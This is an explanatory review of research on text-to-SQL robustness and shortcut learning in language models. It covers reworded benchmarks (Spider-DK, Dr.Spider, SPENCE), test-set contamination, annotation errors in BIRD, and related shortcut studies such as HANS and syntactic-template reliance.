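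The full test changes numbers like this one, which set how many rows to return or how large a count must be, by at most ten. PICARD's execution accuracy fell from 83.2% to 77.1%, a drop of eight questions out of 131. T5-3B without value linking rose from 81.7% to 82.4%, and Codex also improved slightly, so not every model makes this mistake.

RAT-SQL + BERT lost far more, from 77.9% to 58.8%, but its exact match rose from 66.4% to 67.2%. Because exact match ignores values, the parser must still have chosen the right clauses but put the wrong numbers in them. PICARD's exact match fell by about seven points, which fits the example, where the clauses themselves are wrong. The two parsers seem to have failed for different reasons. However, up to five of the 131 questions can be variants of the same original, so a few difficult originals could account for much of PICARD's loss.

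### When no single column has the answer

Sometimes no single column matches what the user asks for. A user may ask about income when the table has separate columns for salary and stock. Spider mostly leaves such cases out. Yu and colleagues excluded questions that need arithmetic, such as how long a person lived when the table has only the years of birth and death.

*Bridging the Generalization Gap in Text-to-SQL Parsing with Schema Expansion* (Zhao, Su and colleagues, 2022) introduced two tests of these calculations. The first uses invented questions about finance, sports and science. SmBoP got 85.3% right by exact match when it was trained and tested on the same subjects. When it was trained on two subjects and tested on the third, it got between 20.1% and 28.8% right.

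Low scores on a new subject are partly unavoidable. A parser that wasn't trained on the formula for income has to guess which columns belong in it, much as the students had to guess what counts as a "major" city. The second test is fairer in this respect because it uses real questions about Wikipedia tables, and many of its calculations are ordinary, such as finding the length of a term of office. A table might store a term as "1926-1927", so the parser has to subtract the first year from the second. SmBoP correctly answered 3.2% of the 95 questions with date calculations. Its training data had only 18 such questions, which is a likely cause of the low score.

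Zhao and colleagues' remedy, schema expansion, turns the calculation back into a matching problem. A developer writes a template stating that any column holding a time span also has a duration, equal to the end minus the start. Before the parser receives the table, software applies the template and adds a column called "Term Duration". The parser then only has to write:

```sql
SELECT "Term Duration"
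FROM t
WHERE "Name" = 'Armando Armani'
```

This raised SmBoP's score on the date calculations from 3.2% to 50.2%, and on the whole test from 37.0% to 42.1%. On the invented questions about new subjects, it scored between 69.7% and 77.3%. The parser still has not learned to work out a duration, because the developer supplied that knowledge in a form the parser can use by matching words to column names.

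The method depends on column names meaning what they appear to mean. In one table of a footballer's international goals, the `Score` column gives the score at the time of each goal and the `Result` column gives the final score. A derived column can separate the home and away figures, but it can't indicate which of the two original columns determines whether the team lost.

### Is name matching a fault?

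Database designers choose names that describe what each column holds, so when a user says "age" and the table has an `age` column, picking that column is good practice. Human analysts read the column names too. When the names are clear and users know them, a parser that didn't choose the matching column would make more mistakes.

Gan and colleagues took roughly this view in the Spider-DK paper, although all three had also worked on Spider-Syn. They considered the drop in accuracy "somehow expected" when questions don't contain column names, because removing the names breaks the assumption behind schema linking. On this view, lower scores on Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic are unsurprising because both take away an input that the parsers were designed to use.

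The information needed to answer the reworded questions was usually still available, although the objection is fair about the design. Chang and colleagues had SQL experts check them against the correct queries, and crowd workers rated the questions' clarity at 2.6 out of 3, compared with 2.7 for Spider's originals. An analyst who finds no column called "nation" looks through the others and chooses `country`. The parsers could often do this too. RAT-SQL + BERT answered 48.2% of Spider-Syn correctly and lost fewer points than plain RAT-SQL, which suggests that pretraining had given it some knowledge of synonyms.

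Matching words to column names is a sound first step, but it becomes a shortcut when the parser has no adequate alternative. The difference can't show on ordinary Spider questions, which usually contain a match. T5-type questions expose a separate weakness, because the match is present and correct but the parser also treats the matching word as an instruction.

The name tests are weaker evidence than the age-order questions on whether parsers apply what they were taught. Spider's training questions show that "from old to young" can call for ascending order, but they contain few synonyms for column names, so a parser that misses "nation" may never have been taught that synonym. Li and colleagues' reorganised databases provide more direct evidence, since RAT-SQL had trained on those exact questions and still wrote the wrong query for more than a third of the altered set.

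## Do current language models still fail when a question is reworded?

Rewording a question still lowers the accuracy of most language models, though by less than it did for parsers in 2021. It is hard to say how much of the remaining loss comes from failing to apply domain knowledge, because the models may have trained on the test questions and many reference answers are wrong.

### Spider-DK and Dr.Spider in 2026

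Zhang and colleagues ran a range of models on Spider's development questions and on Spider-DK, the 2021 test of domain knowledge. About half of the Spider-DK questions are unaltered, so the last column estimates accuracy on the 265 altered ones, assuming each system did as well on the unaltered questions as on the whole development set. The last row comes from Fu and colleagues. Accuracy is execution accuracy, in per cent, and sizes are in billions of weights.

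| System | Size | Spider | Spider-DK | Altered questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | unpublished | 81.9 | 70.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | unpublished | 83.8 | 71.8 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, prompted | 7 | 82.3 | 70.9 | 59 |
| OmniSQL, fine-tuned | 7 | 86.2 | 76.1 | 66 |
| VCoT-SQL, fine-tuned | 7 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 65 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, corrected by GPT-5.4 | 7, plus GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 80.9 | 75 |
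| SQLoom, fine-tuned | 1.7 | 88.7 | at least 88.1 | at least 87 |

The same estimate for RESDSQL, the T5-based parser from 2023, is 48%. Parsers have improved, but most of these systems still do much worse on the altered questions than on ordinary ones.

Small differences in scores between papers mean little here. Zhang and colleagues report that CodeS-7B scores 66.9% on Spider-DK, while Nan and colleagues report 72.0% for the same model, apparently after different fine-tuning.

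SQLoom is the exception, losing almost nothing on Spider-DK. Fu and colleagues report that systems built by prompting larger models lost between 8.8 and 12.1 points on the same test. SQLoom's training includes questions edited so that part of the query has to change, which is close to how Gan and colleagues made Spider-DK. In the last training stage, the input also contains up to three similar solved questions about the same database. If the Spider-DK questions came with such examples too, SQLoom had help that the other systems lacked.

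Other kinds of rewording now reduce accuracy less than rewording that requires domain knowledge. GPT-4o scored 82.9% on Spider-Realistic, where the questions mostly don't name the columns, no worse than on ordinary Spider. In 2020, RAT-SQL + BERT lost ten points on Spider-Realistic. On Spider-Syn, which replaces the words for tables and columns with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 74.2%, about eight points lower than on Spider. It lost 11 points on Spider-DK, the domain-knowledge test, even though half of that test is unaltered.

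Zhang and colleagues also ran VCoT-SQL on the 17 before-and-after tests of Dr.Spider:

| What changes | Tests | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database | 3 | 87.0 | 73.5 |
| The wording of the question | 9 | 87.3 | 76.6 |
| The SQL that the question calls for | 5 | 86.6 | 84.2 |
| All tests | 17 | 87.1 | 78.3 |

VCoT-SQL is far more accurate overall than PICARD was in 2023, but it too loses the most accuracy when the database changes and the question stays the same.

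### Why the 2021 scores are not a baseline

RAT-SQL + GAP scored 44.1% exact match on Spider-DK in 2021, and VCoT-SQL scored 76.8% execution accuracy in 2026. Because the metrics differ, the 33-point difference doesn't measure progress.

No fixed correction can convert exact match into execution accuracy, because the two scores can move in opposite directions. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with and without written reasoning, the reasoning raised execution accuracy on Spider from 77.0% to 82.2% but lowered exact match from 47.6% to 44.7%. RESDSQL is a fairer baseline for VCoT-SQL, since its execution accuracy on Spider-DK is known to be 66.0%. VCoT-SQL improves on that by about 11 points.

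Execution accuracy somewhat overstates how well parsers perform. In *SynSQL* (2026), every system tested scored lower when its queries also had to be correct on additional, artificially generated database contents. On Spider, this stricter test reversed the ranking of two systems whose scores had been nearly equal.

### Evidence on the newest models

Nobody seems to have published Spider-DK or Dr.Spider scores for the strongest general models of late 2026. The closest evidence is the experiment in which GPT-5.4 corrected the queries of a fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model rather than writing its own. Its corrections added 4.1 points on Spider-DK, or about 22 questions, but only 1.0 point on ordinary Spider questions. A small model trained to make the same kind of corrections added 0.4 points on Spider-DK. This suggests that the stronger model could apply knowledge that the smaller one lacked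 or failed to use.

Current language models have little room to improve on questions in their original wording. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), GPT-5.1 answered Spider's development questions, and GPT-5.4 graded 92.6% of the answers as right. This grading is more lenient than comparing results mechanically.

*SQLStructEval* (2026) tested language models on manually checked paraphrases of 200 Spider questions. Rewording often changed the structure of the SQL, with the least effect on the two Claude 4.5 models. But a query with a different structure can still be correct, so the test doesn't show how many answers became wrong.

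### Ten rewordings of every question

The most systematic test of rewording is *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, April 2026). It examines whether language models do well on public benchmarks because the questions were in their training data, which researchers call contamination. A model that has memorized a question should do worse as the wording moves away from the original.

Their procedure has four steps:

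1. GPT-5 receives the database schema and the reference query, and writes ten questions that the query would answer.
2. Software parses each paraphrase and the original question into trees, in which every word hangs from the word it depends on. It then counts the fewest words it must insert, delete or replace to turn one tree into the other. This count is the tree edit distance.
3. The ten paraphrases are ranked by this distance, from 1 (closest to the original) to 10 (furthest away). A separate measure of similarity in meaning removes those that have drifted too far.
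4. Each model answers the original and the paraphrases, and the team compares execution accuracy at each rank with accuracy on the same questions in their original wording.

For example, "How many singers do we have?" becomes "How many singers are recorded in the database?" Only the words after "how many singers" change.

The six models were GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. Besides Spider and BIRD, the team used SParC and CoSQL, two datasets of conversations about databases. In these two, they reworded only the last question of each conversation.

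| Benchmark | Released | Change in accuracy as the wording moves away | Mean Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | Falls from rank 1 on, by more than 10 to 15 points at ranks 8–10 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | Steady or slightly up until rank 3, then falls, in some cases by more than 10 to 15 points | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | Slightly up at first, then falls from about rank 6 | −0.71 |
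| BIRD | May 2023 | Stays close to zero throughout | −0.35 |

Kendall's τ measures how consistently accuracy falls with rank. Ten ranks form 45 pairs. A pair is concordant if the more distant paraphrase has the better result relative to the original wording, and discordant if it has the worse one. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{45}$$

A value of −1 means that accuracy fell at every step, and 0 means that it rose as often as it fell. Llama 3.1 405B had a value of −0.96 on Spider, so its accuracy was lower at the more distant rank in 44 of the 45 pairs. The average of −0.35 on BIRD corresponds to about 30 of the 45 pairs.

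τ depends only on the order of the results, so a model that loses a tenth of a point at each rank gets the same τ of −1 as one that loses three points at each rank. Only the accuracies show the size of the loss. On BIRD, five of the six confidence intervals for τ include zero, but each model has only ten ranks, so the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate trend.

### Had the models met the questions before?

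Safarzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models show signs of contamination on the older benchmarks and hardly any on BIRD. They argue that if the models were merely bad at handling paraphrases, accuracy should fall on all four benchmarks.

Contamination could cause a model to fail to apply domain knowledge. A model that has memorised the Spider question about the average age of all dogs, together with its query, might reproduce that query when asked about abandoned dogs and omit the condition that selects them. RAT-SQL + GAP made the same mistake without having trained on that question, but a language model could make it from memory. Contamination could also hide a failure, because Spider-DK has been public since 2021 and a model may have trained on its answers.

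The dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Spider, SParC and CoSQL use the same databases and came from largely the same researchers within 13 months, so the comparison is mostly between one group of related datasets and BIRD. BIRD had also been public for more than a year when the first of the six models came out, so the models could have trained on it too, though it has probably been copied less often than Spider.

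The curves are also inconclusive evidence of contamination. Safarzadeh and colleagues define contamination-like behaviour as high stability for close paraphrases followed by a sharp fall. SParC and CoSQL fit this description better than Spider, where accuracy falls from the first rank. A model that had memorised the exact wording might well fail at once, but if both patterns count as signs of contamination, almost any fall in accuracy would count.

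The paper tests several other explanations for the drop in accuracy. Paraphrases at different ranks are about equally long. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy still fell with rank among paraphrases that shared a similar proportion of words with the original. In the several failures examined, no paraphrase had lost the words that point to tables and columns.

Next they had Llama 4 Maverick write the Spider paraphrases instead of GPT-5. Accuracy still fell steadily:

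| Model | Original wording (%) | Rank 10, paraphrased by Llama 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4 | 68.4 |
| o3-mini | 76.4 | 70.2 |

These losses of six to eight points are smaller than the 10 to 15 points lost with GPT-5's paraphrases, so the size of the loss depends partly on the source of the paraphrases. *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025) reports a similar loss with another set of paraphrases, from 77.1% to 66.9% for Llama 3.3 70B.

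### Were the paraphrases fair?

Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning of the question. Annotators compared the paraphrases ranked 1, 5 and 10 for each of 100 Spider questions with the originals, and judged just over 85% of the 300 equivalent. The share didn't vary systematically with rank.

If the remaining 15% or so made the reference answer wrong, they could lower a model's accuracy by more than ten points at every rank. That would explain much of the immediate fall on Spider, but not why accuracy keeps falling from rank 1 to rank 10. But the check covered only 100 paraphrases per rank, so it could easily have missed a difference of several points between the ranks.

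In one of the published failures, the original question asks for "all distinct countries" of singers above the age of 20. The paraphrase at rank 8 asks "from how many unique countries" they come. The model counted the countries, which correctly answers the paraphrase but doesn't match the reference. The model made genuine errors at ranks 3, 4 and 9, where the paraphrases asked for the unique or different countries and it left out `DISTINCT`, the keyword that removes repeats.

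By contrast, three SQL experts reviewed the paraphrases in Dr.Spider, according to *SQLSpace* (2025). Faulty rewording is therefore less likely to explain VCoT-SQL's loss of 10.7 points on that benchmark's question tests.

The annotators checked no paraphrases from BIRD, where writing questions from the reference query can change how hard they are. One BIRD question asks about schools under the "Elementary School District", which the database stores as code 52 in a column called `DOC`. Most of its paraphrases ask for schools with "a DOC value of 52" or something close to it. These may be easier than the original because they give the model the column and the code, though BIRD's written hint may already contain the code, in which case the model gains less. Another question asks about "District Community Day Schools", but all ten of its paraphrases ask about schools in general, which should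 make the reference answer harder to reach.

Paraphrases that are easier because they reveal a code or drop a condition could offset the errors caused by unfamiliar wording and keep accuracy on BIRD flat. This would also explain why most models did slightly better on the closest BIRD paraphrases than on the original questions. It is only a possibility, because nobody has counted how many such paraphrases there are.

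BIRD's lower scores can't by themselves explain the flat curve. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o-mini answered 82.9% of Spider's development questions correctly and 60.4% of BIRD's. If rewording spoiled the same share of correct answers on both, a 12-point loss on Spider would mean a loss of about nine points on BIRD, which would be easy to see.

SPENCE therefore gives good evidence that these models depend on the wording of Spider's questions, but much weaker evidence that they memorised the questions. A model that had never trained on these questions could produce the same curve if it had learned general habits from many similar ones.

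### A dataset kept out of reach

A more direct way to test for contamination is to write new questions that no model can have trained on. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) did this in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL* with a dataset called Termite. It has 202 questions over ten databases, which they built by hand rather than taking from the web. They distribute it encrypted so that search engines and the software that collects training data can't read it.

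Termite had to be about as hard as Spider for a lower score on it to be meaningful. The team therefore matched the number of tables per database (4.0, against 4.2 in Spider), the number of columns per table, the share of abbreviated names and the mix of easy and hard queries. Ten people who knew SQL then tried to pick the correct query from three options for each of a sample of questions. They were right 94% of the time on Termite and 91% on Spider.

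GPT-3.5 nevertheless did significantly worse on Termite. Ranaldi and colleagues also hid a quarter of the column names in each database and asked the model to fill them in, and its answers showed clear knowledge of Spider's databases. When the researchers removed information about how the tables connect, GPT-3.5 coped better on Spider than on Termite, as one would expect if it had memorized the missing parts.

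This is stronger evidence of contamination than SPENCE's, because it includes a test of memory that doesn't depend on paraphrases. However, the two datasets may not be perfectly matched in difficulty. People got over 90% right on both, but they only had to choose among three queries, which is much easier than writing one, so their scores could hide a moderate difference. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, so the size of its loss is weak evidence about current ones. But if a model from that period already knew Spider's development databases, later models trained on more of the web may well know them too.

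### What BIRD's hints can separate

When a model fails on a Spider question, it is often unclear whether it lacked some knowledge or failed to use it. BIRD's written hints make this easier to tell. For example, one question asks which "state special schools" have the most pupils in certain grades, and the hint is that state special schools have `DOC = 31`. No model could work out the number 31 from the question alone, but if a model leaves out the condition even when given the hint, missing knowledge isn't the reason.

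Running a model with and without the hints sorts the questions into three groups:

- If the model is right without the hint, it didn't need the help.
- If it is right only with the hint, it either lacked the knowledge or had it and didn't apply it until reminded.
- If it is wrong even with the hint, something else is usually at fault, such as the way it joined the tables, or it ignored the hint.

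The middle group is ambiguous when the hint concerns something a model probably knows. A hint about an internal code supplies missing information, but a hint that the slowest lap has the longest time is only a reminder, like telling a parser that older people have earlier birth dates.

The effect of the hints varies a lot between systems. The models that Nan and colleagues examined lost more than ten points without them. SQLoom scored 76.8% on BIRD with hints and 73.4% without, a difference of only about 52 questions out of 1,534. Missing knowledge of the kind in the hints therefore explains only a small part of SQLoom's errors.

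Current general models also get many BIRD questions wrong, at least by the official scoring. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%, while Google's specialised system scored 80.0%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. On BIRD's leaderboard, data engineers and database students score 93.0% with the hints.

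Ignoring a hint is a different failure from the one Gan and colleagues described, because a hint states the knowledge next to the question. A model might follow every hint and still not have learned the rule behind "from old to young".

### When the reference answer is wrong

BIRD's official scores are not good evidence of how often models fail, because its reference answers are often unreliable. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had an AI agent examine 498 BIRD questions and run test queries on the databases. SQL experts then checked each suspected error and looked for similar ones. They found a fault in 263 questions, or 52.8%. An earlier audit had found a fault rate of 32.3%.

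The most common fault, in 152 of the 263 questions, was a reference query based on a misunderstanding of the data, such as ignoring that an event can have several budget entries. Another 78 questions were ambiguous. The domain knowledge was wrong in 28 of the 263. The hint for the question about state special schools equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. Another hint calculates a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which is a year too high for anyone who hasn't yet had their birthday that year, so a model that calculated the age correctly could be marked wrong.

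Jin and Zhu then took 100 random questions from BIRD's full development set, corrected the 48 that had errors, and tested 16 systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, so the original references misjudged about a quarter of the answers. The effect differed widely between systems:

| System | Original questions (%) | Corrected questions (%) |
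|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62 | 81 |
| CodeS-15B, fine-tuned | 56 | 52 |

CHESS rose from seventh place to a tie for first. CodeS-15B lost two of its points because it had made the same mistake as the annotators, leaving out `DISTINCT` when counting. It may have learned this from BIRD's training questions, though two examples are too few to tell. With 100 questions, each score is uncertain by about ten points, but the corrections clearly affect some systems far more than others.

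The human score of 93.0% is hard to reconcile with these findings, because people working independently could hardly agree so often with references that are wrong this often. BIRD's hidden test set, on which the people were scored, may contain fewer errors, or the people may have followed the same conventions as the annotators.

Venkat and Anjali point out that general models can also lose marks for the form of their answers. Under BIRD's official rule, an answer is wrong if it gives names where the reference has ID numbers, or 0.83 where the reference has 83%. GPT-5.1 got only 54.2% right by this rule, even with the hints. A fine-tuned model can learn the expected form from the training data, which may be one reason why VCoT-SQL, with 7 billion weights, scored 66.8% on BIRD, above GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o.

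Because so many references are doubtful, the questions a model missed despite a hint can't simply be counted as failures to use knowledge. The gain from adding hints is also suspect, since Jin and Zhu had to correct the hints for 17 of their 100 questions, and a model can gain a point by following a wrong hint.

Annotation errors affect the rewording tests less. Spider has errors too, and Fu and colleagues corrected 378 of its training annotations. In 163 cases, the scoring had rejected a correct prediction. In 71, the reference returned more columns than the question asked for, in 37 it returned too few, and in 31 its logic contradicted the question. But SPENCE and Dr.Spider, like Spider-DK, compare scores before and after a change, so most errors of this kind lower both scores and have little effect on the difference. However, a question already marked wrong can't score lower after rewording.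 This may apply to many BIRD questions, so faulty references could account for some of the stability of BIRD scores under rewording.

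## Do language models take similar shortcuts outside databases?

Language models also take shortcuts in tasks unrelated to databases. Some models from 2019 almost always followed a wrong rule. Current models usually take the deciding fact into account, but a familiar cue can still outweigh it. They also make the opposite mistake and act on a condition that doesn't apply.

### Stars, moons and cows

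*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many failures of neural networks have the same cause, shortcut learning. Its simplest example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout, but does no better than chance when position no longer predicts the shape, because it learned to classify the shapes by where they were and ignored what they looked like.

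At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The pictures don't show which rule the designer intended. Real photographs can be ambiguous in the same way. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but that rule fails for a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that collecting more photographs would help much, because most of the additional cows would be on grass too.

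Spider is slightly different because its training questions include some exceptions, such as sorting from old to young by date of birth. A closer comparison is a task where a few training examples contradict the shortcut.

### Word overlap in sentence inference

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. A standard training set for this, MNLI, has about 393,000 pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using three rules that usually work on MNLI:

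| Rule: the second sentence follows if… | First sentence | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| it is a complete grammatical part of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

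In the training data, 2,158 pairs support the word-overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right for about 89% of these pairs. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation without giving up the first one.

The team then generated HANS, a test set of 30,000 new pairs, half of which break the rules. They avoided implausible sentences such as "The book read the student". Where an example depended on how a verb is used, they chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant use, so unfamiliar verbs can't explain much of the failure. Spider-DK has no comparable safeguard against unfamiliar wording.

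Four models, including BERT, got nearly all the pairs right when the rules gave the correct answer, but most scores were below 10% when the rules gave the wrong one. Guessing would have given 50%. Parsers also scored below chance on the age-order questions, and in both cases this suggests that the models were following a wrong rule rather than guessing. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other research had shown that BERT can keep track of a sentence's subject, so McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to MNLI having too few counterexamples.

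### What a few counterexamples can do

Later models did better on HANS, and Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, investigated why. They trained several models on MNLI for 20 passes through the data. RoBERTa is a model with the same architecture as BERT and about ten times as much pretraining text. The scores are percentages:

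| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT, base size | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT, large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs in HANS, so a model that always follows them scores 50%. RoBERTa scored 77.1%. If it got nearly all of that half right, it got only slightly more than half of the other pairs right.

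The team's explanation is that pretrained models make better use of rare exceptions. They counted 727 pairs in MNLI that contradict the word-overlap rule. The HANS study counted 261, presumably using a narrower definition. To test the explanation, the team removed pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, starting with those that shared the most words. After they removed 6.4%, most pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random didn't cause this drop.

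The 6.4% appears to be a share of the whole training set, so it would be about 25,000 pairs. The models may therefore have learned from many pairs with high but incomplete overlap, as well as from the 727 clear exceptions. Either way, pretraining alone didn't teach the models the right rule, and they needed examples of it in the task's training data.

The number of examples a model needs depends on the rule. Tu and colleagues also trained models to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. The training set of 364,000 pairs has 247 exceptions in which the two questions use exactly the same words but differ in meaning. On a test made of such pairs, BERT scored 36.1% with pretraining and 40.6% without it. When the team trained models directly on pairs like those in the two tests, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the question pairs, even with nearly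 12,000 examples. The questions are longer and grammatically more complex than the HANS sentences.

Longer training also improved BERT's accuracy on HANS, which kept rising until about the tenth pass, while its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stopped improving after about three. A team that stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off would miss most of that improvement. Researchers who choose a parser by its score on Spider's development set could make the same mistake, since few questions in that set contradict the shortcuts.

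The age-order questions may also need many examples, which would help explain why pretraining improved parsers' scores on them only a little.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

More recent language models can also learn to associate a sentence's grammar with its subject area. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to the question "Where is Paris located?" The model may still answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has a similar sequence of parts of speech.

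To study this under control, they made a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia. Each fact links two names by a relation, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Every relation got its own grammatical pattern, and the wording was deliberately neutral. All the facts about countries, for instance, used a sentence like "Catalonia is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Spain". The team fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open language model, on these sentences at three sizes: 1, 7 and 13 billion weights. Each model then had to supply the second name in five kinds of sentence:

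| Wording | Example for the country relation | Keeps the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | yes |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | yes |
| Opposites | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | yes |
| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | yes |
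| Paraphrase | "a fundamental association exists between" the two names | no |

They also tested each pair of names in a sentence pattern that belonged to another relation, for example a place and its country in the pattern for genres. The table gives the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models, first with the relation's own pattern and then with another relation's:

| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
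|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Opposites | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the wrong pattern, the 13-billion-parameter model gave less than half as many correct answers, and larger models were no more resistant than small ones. Versions without instruction tuning gave similar results. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models associated each pattern with a subject area. They also conclude that grammar can override meaning, because the models scored almost as well on the "opposite" sentences as on the originals.

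The finding about the wrong pattern is solid, but it's less surprising than it looks because the wording was so neutral that little besides the pattern indicated which relation the sentence was about. Given "Catalonia" in the pattern for saying what kind of thing something is, one model answered "province". The scoring counted this as wrong because the expected answer was "Spain", but "province" was a reasonable answer after this training. The experiment shows that models can learn to use a grammatical pattern as a cue, but it doesn't show that they rely on it when a better cue is available.

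The claim that grammar overrides meaning is weaker. The example of an opposite sentence is a double negative that keeps the original meaning, because to "lack a detachment" from something is to be connected with it. The random-word sentences are a better test, since they have the right pattern but no sensible meaning. No instruction-tuned model scored above 0.24 on them with the relation's own pattern, whereas scores would have stayed high if the pattern alone were enough.

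### Or did the models just remember the names?

A model might answer "France" to almost any sentence containing "Paris" because the two names often occur together. Shaib and colleagues considered this objection. A model that only recalled pairs of names would give the same answer when the pattern changed, so its score shouldn't fall. The large drops in the synthetic experiment therefore rule out recall as the whole explanation, although it may well explain the answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

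The team then tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions for language models. One task is to label the mood of a tweet, and another, E-SNLI, is a form of sentence inference. For each item, they treated the instruction patterns that a model had answered correctly as familiar, and the others as unfamiliar. They then replaced words in the instructions with synonyms:

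| Model | Tweets: familiar → unfamiliar pattern | Inference: familiar → unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |

Some of these drops are as large as those in the synthetic experiment, but they are much weaker evidence. Sorting the patterns by whether the model had already succeeded creates part of the difference, because a model that fails on an item will often fail again when a few words change. The samples also look very small. GPT-4o-mini's scores on tweets with familiar patterns, across four kinds of rewording, were 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.88. All four are multiples of one eighth, after rounding, which suggests there were only eight prompts. Also, of the four models, only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks.

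The results for other kinds of rewording were mixed. On a news-summary task, GPT-4o-mini's score on opposite-meaning instructions rose from 0.47 to 0.70 when the pattern was unfamiliar, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Llama 4 Maverick's score on the inference task barely changed under any rewording, and the team takes this as a sign that the model had memorised the items. It could also mean that the model sensibly inferred the task from the two sentences and the list of possible labels, despite the garbled instruction.

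### A planted cue that only sometimes worked

A cue in the training data can become a shortcut, though it doesn't always. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents (models that can call other software) trained through trial and reward to answer factual questions and solve mathematics problems. The researchers added a label that hints at searching, such as "WEB_INDEX_742", to some of the factual questions, where a web search is useful. When the same label later appeared in simple arithmetic problems, unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 points.

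The researchers also tried the reverse, planting code-related labels in the mathematics problems to see whether the agents would run needless code on factual questions. In most cases the agents didn't. The labels were just as unbalanced as in the first experiment, but the agents' accuracy had improved steadily on factual questions and hardly at all on mathematics. Perhaps an agent attaches a cue to a behaviour mainly when training increasingly rewards that behaviour. If so, we can't predict which shortcuts a model will learn just by counting phrases and outputs in its training set.

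### The same sum in rarer words

A model can also fail because the wording is unusual, even when no cue points to a wrong answer. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, tested this with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each problem 20 times, ten times in common words and ten times in rare ones. To choose the most and least common versions, the team scored each sentence by the geometric mean of its words' frequencies:

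$$F(x) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} f(x_k)\right)^{1/K}$$

Here $x$ is a sentence of $K$ words and $f(x_k)$ is how often the word $x_k$ occurs in public collections of text. Three annotators compared both versions with the original, and the team kept a problem only if all three were certain the meaning was the same. This left 738 of the 1,319 problems.

| Model | Common wording (%) | Rare wording (%) |
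|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.54 | 63.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.70 | 60.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.75 | 80.49 |

Each model lost about eight points, or roughly 60 problems. On commonsense questions, the same treatment lowered scores by only about two points. According to Lu and colleagues, whenever a model solved an arithmetic problem written in rare words, it also solved the version in common words. That is odd, since a few answers usually change in the other direction by chance.

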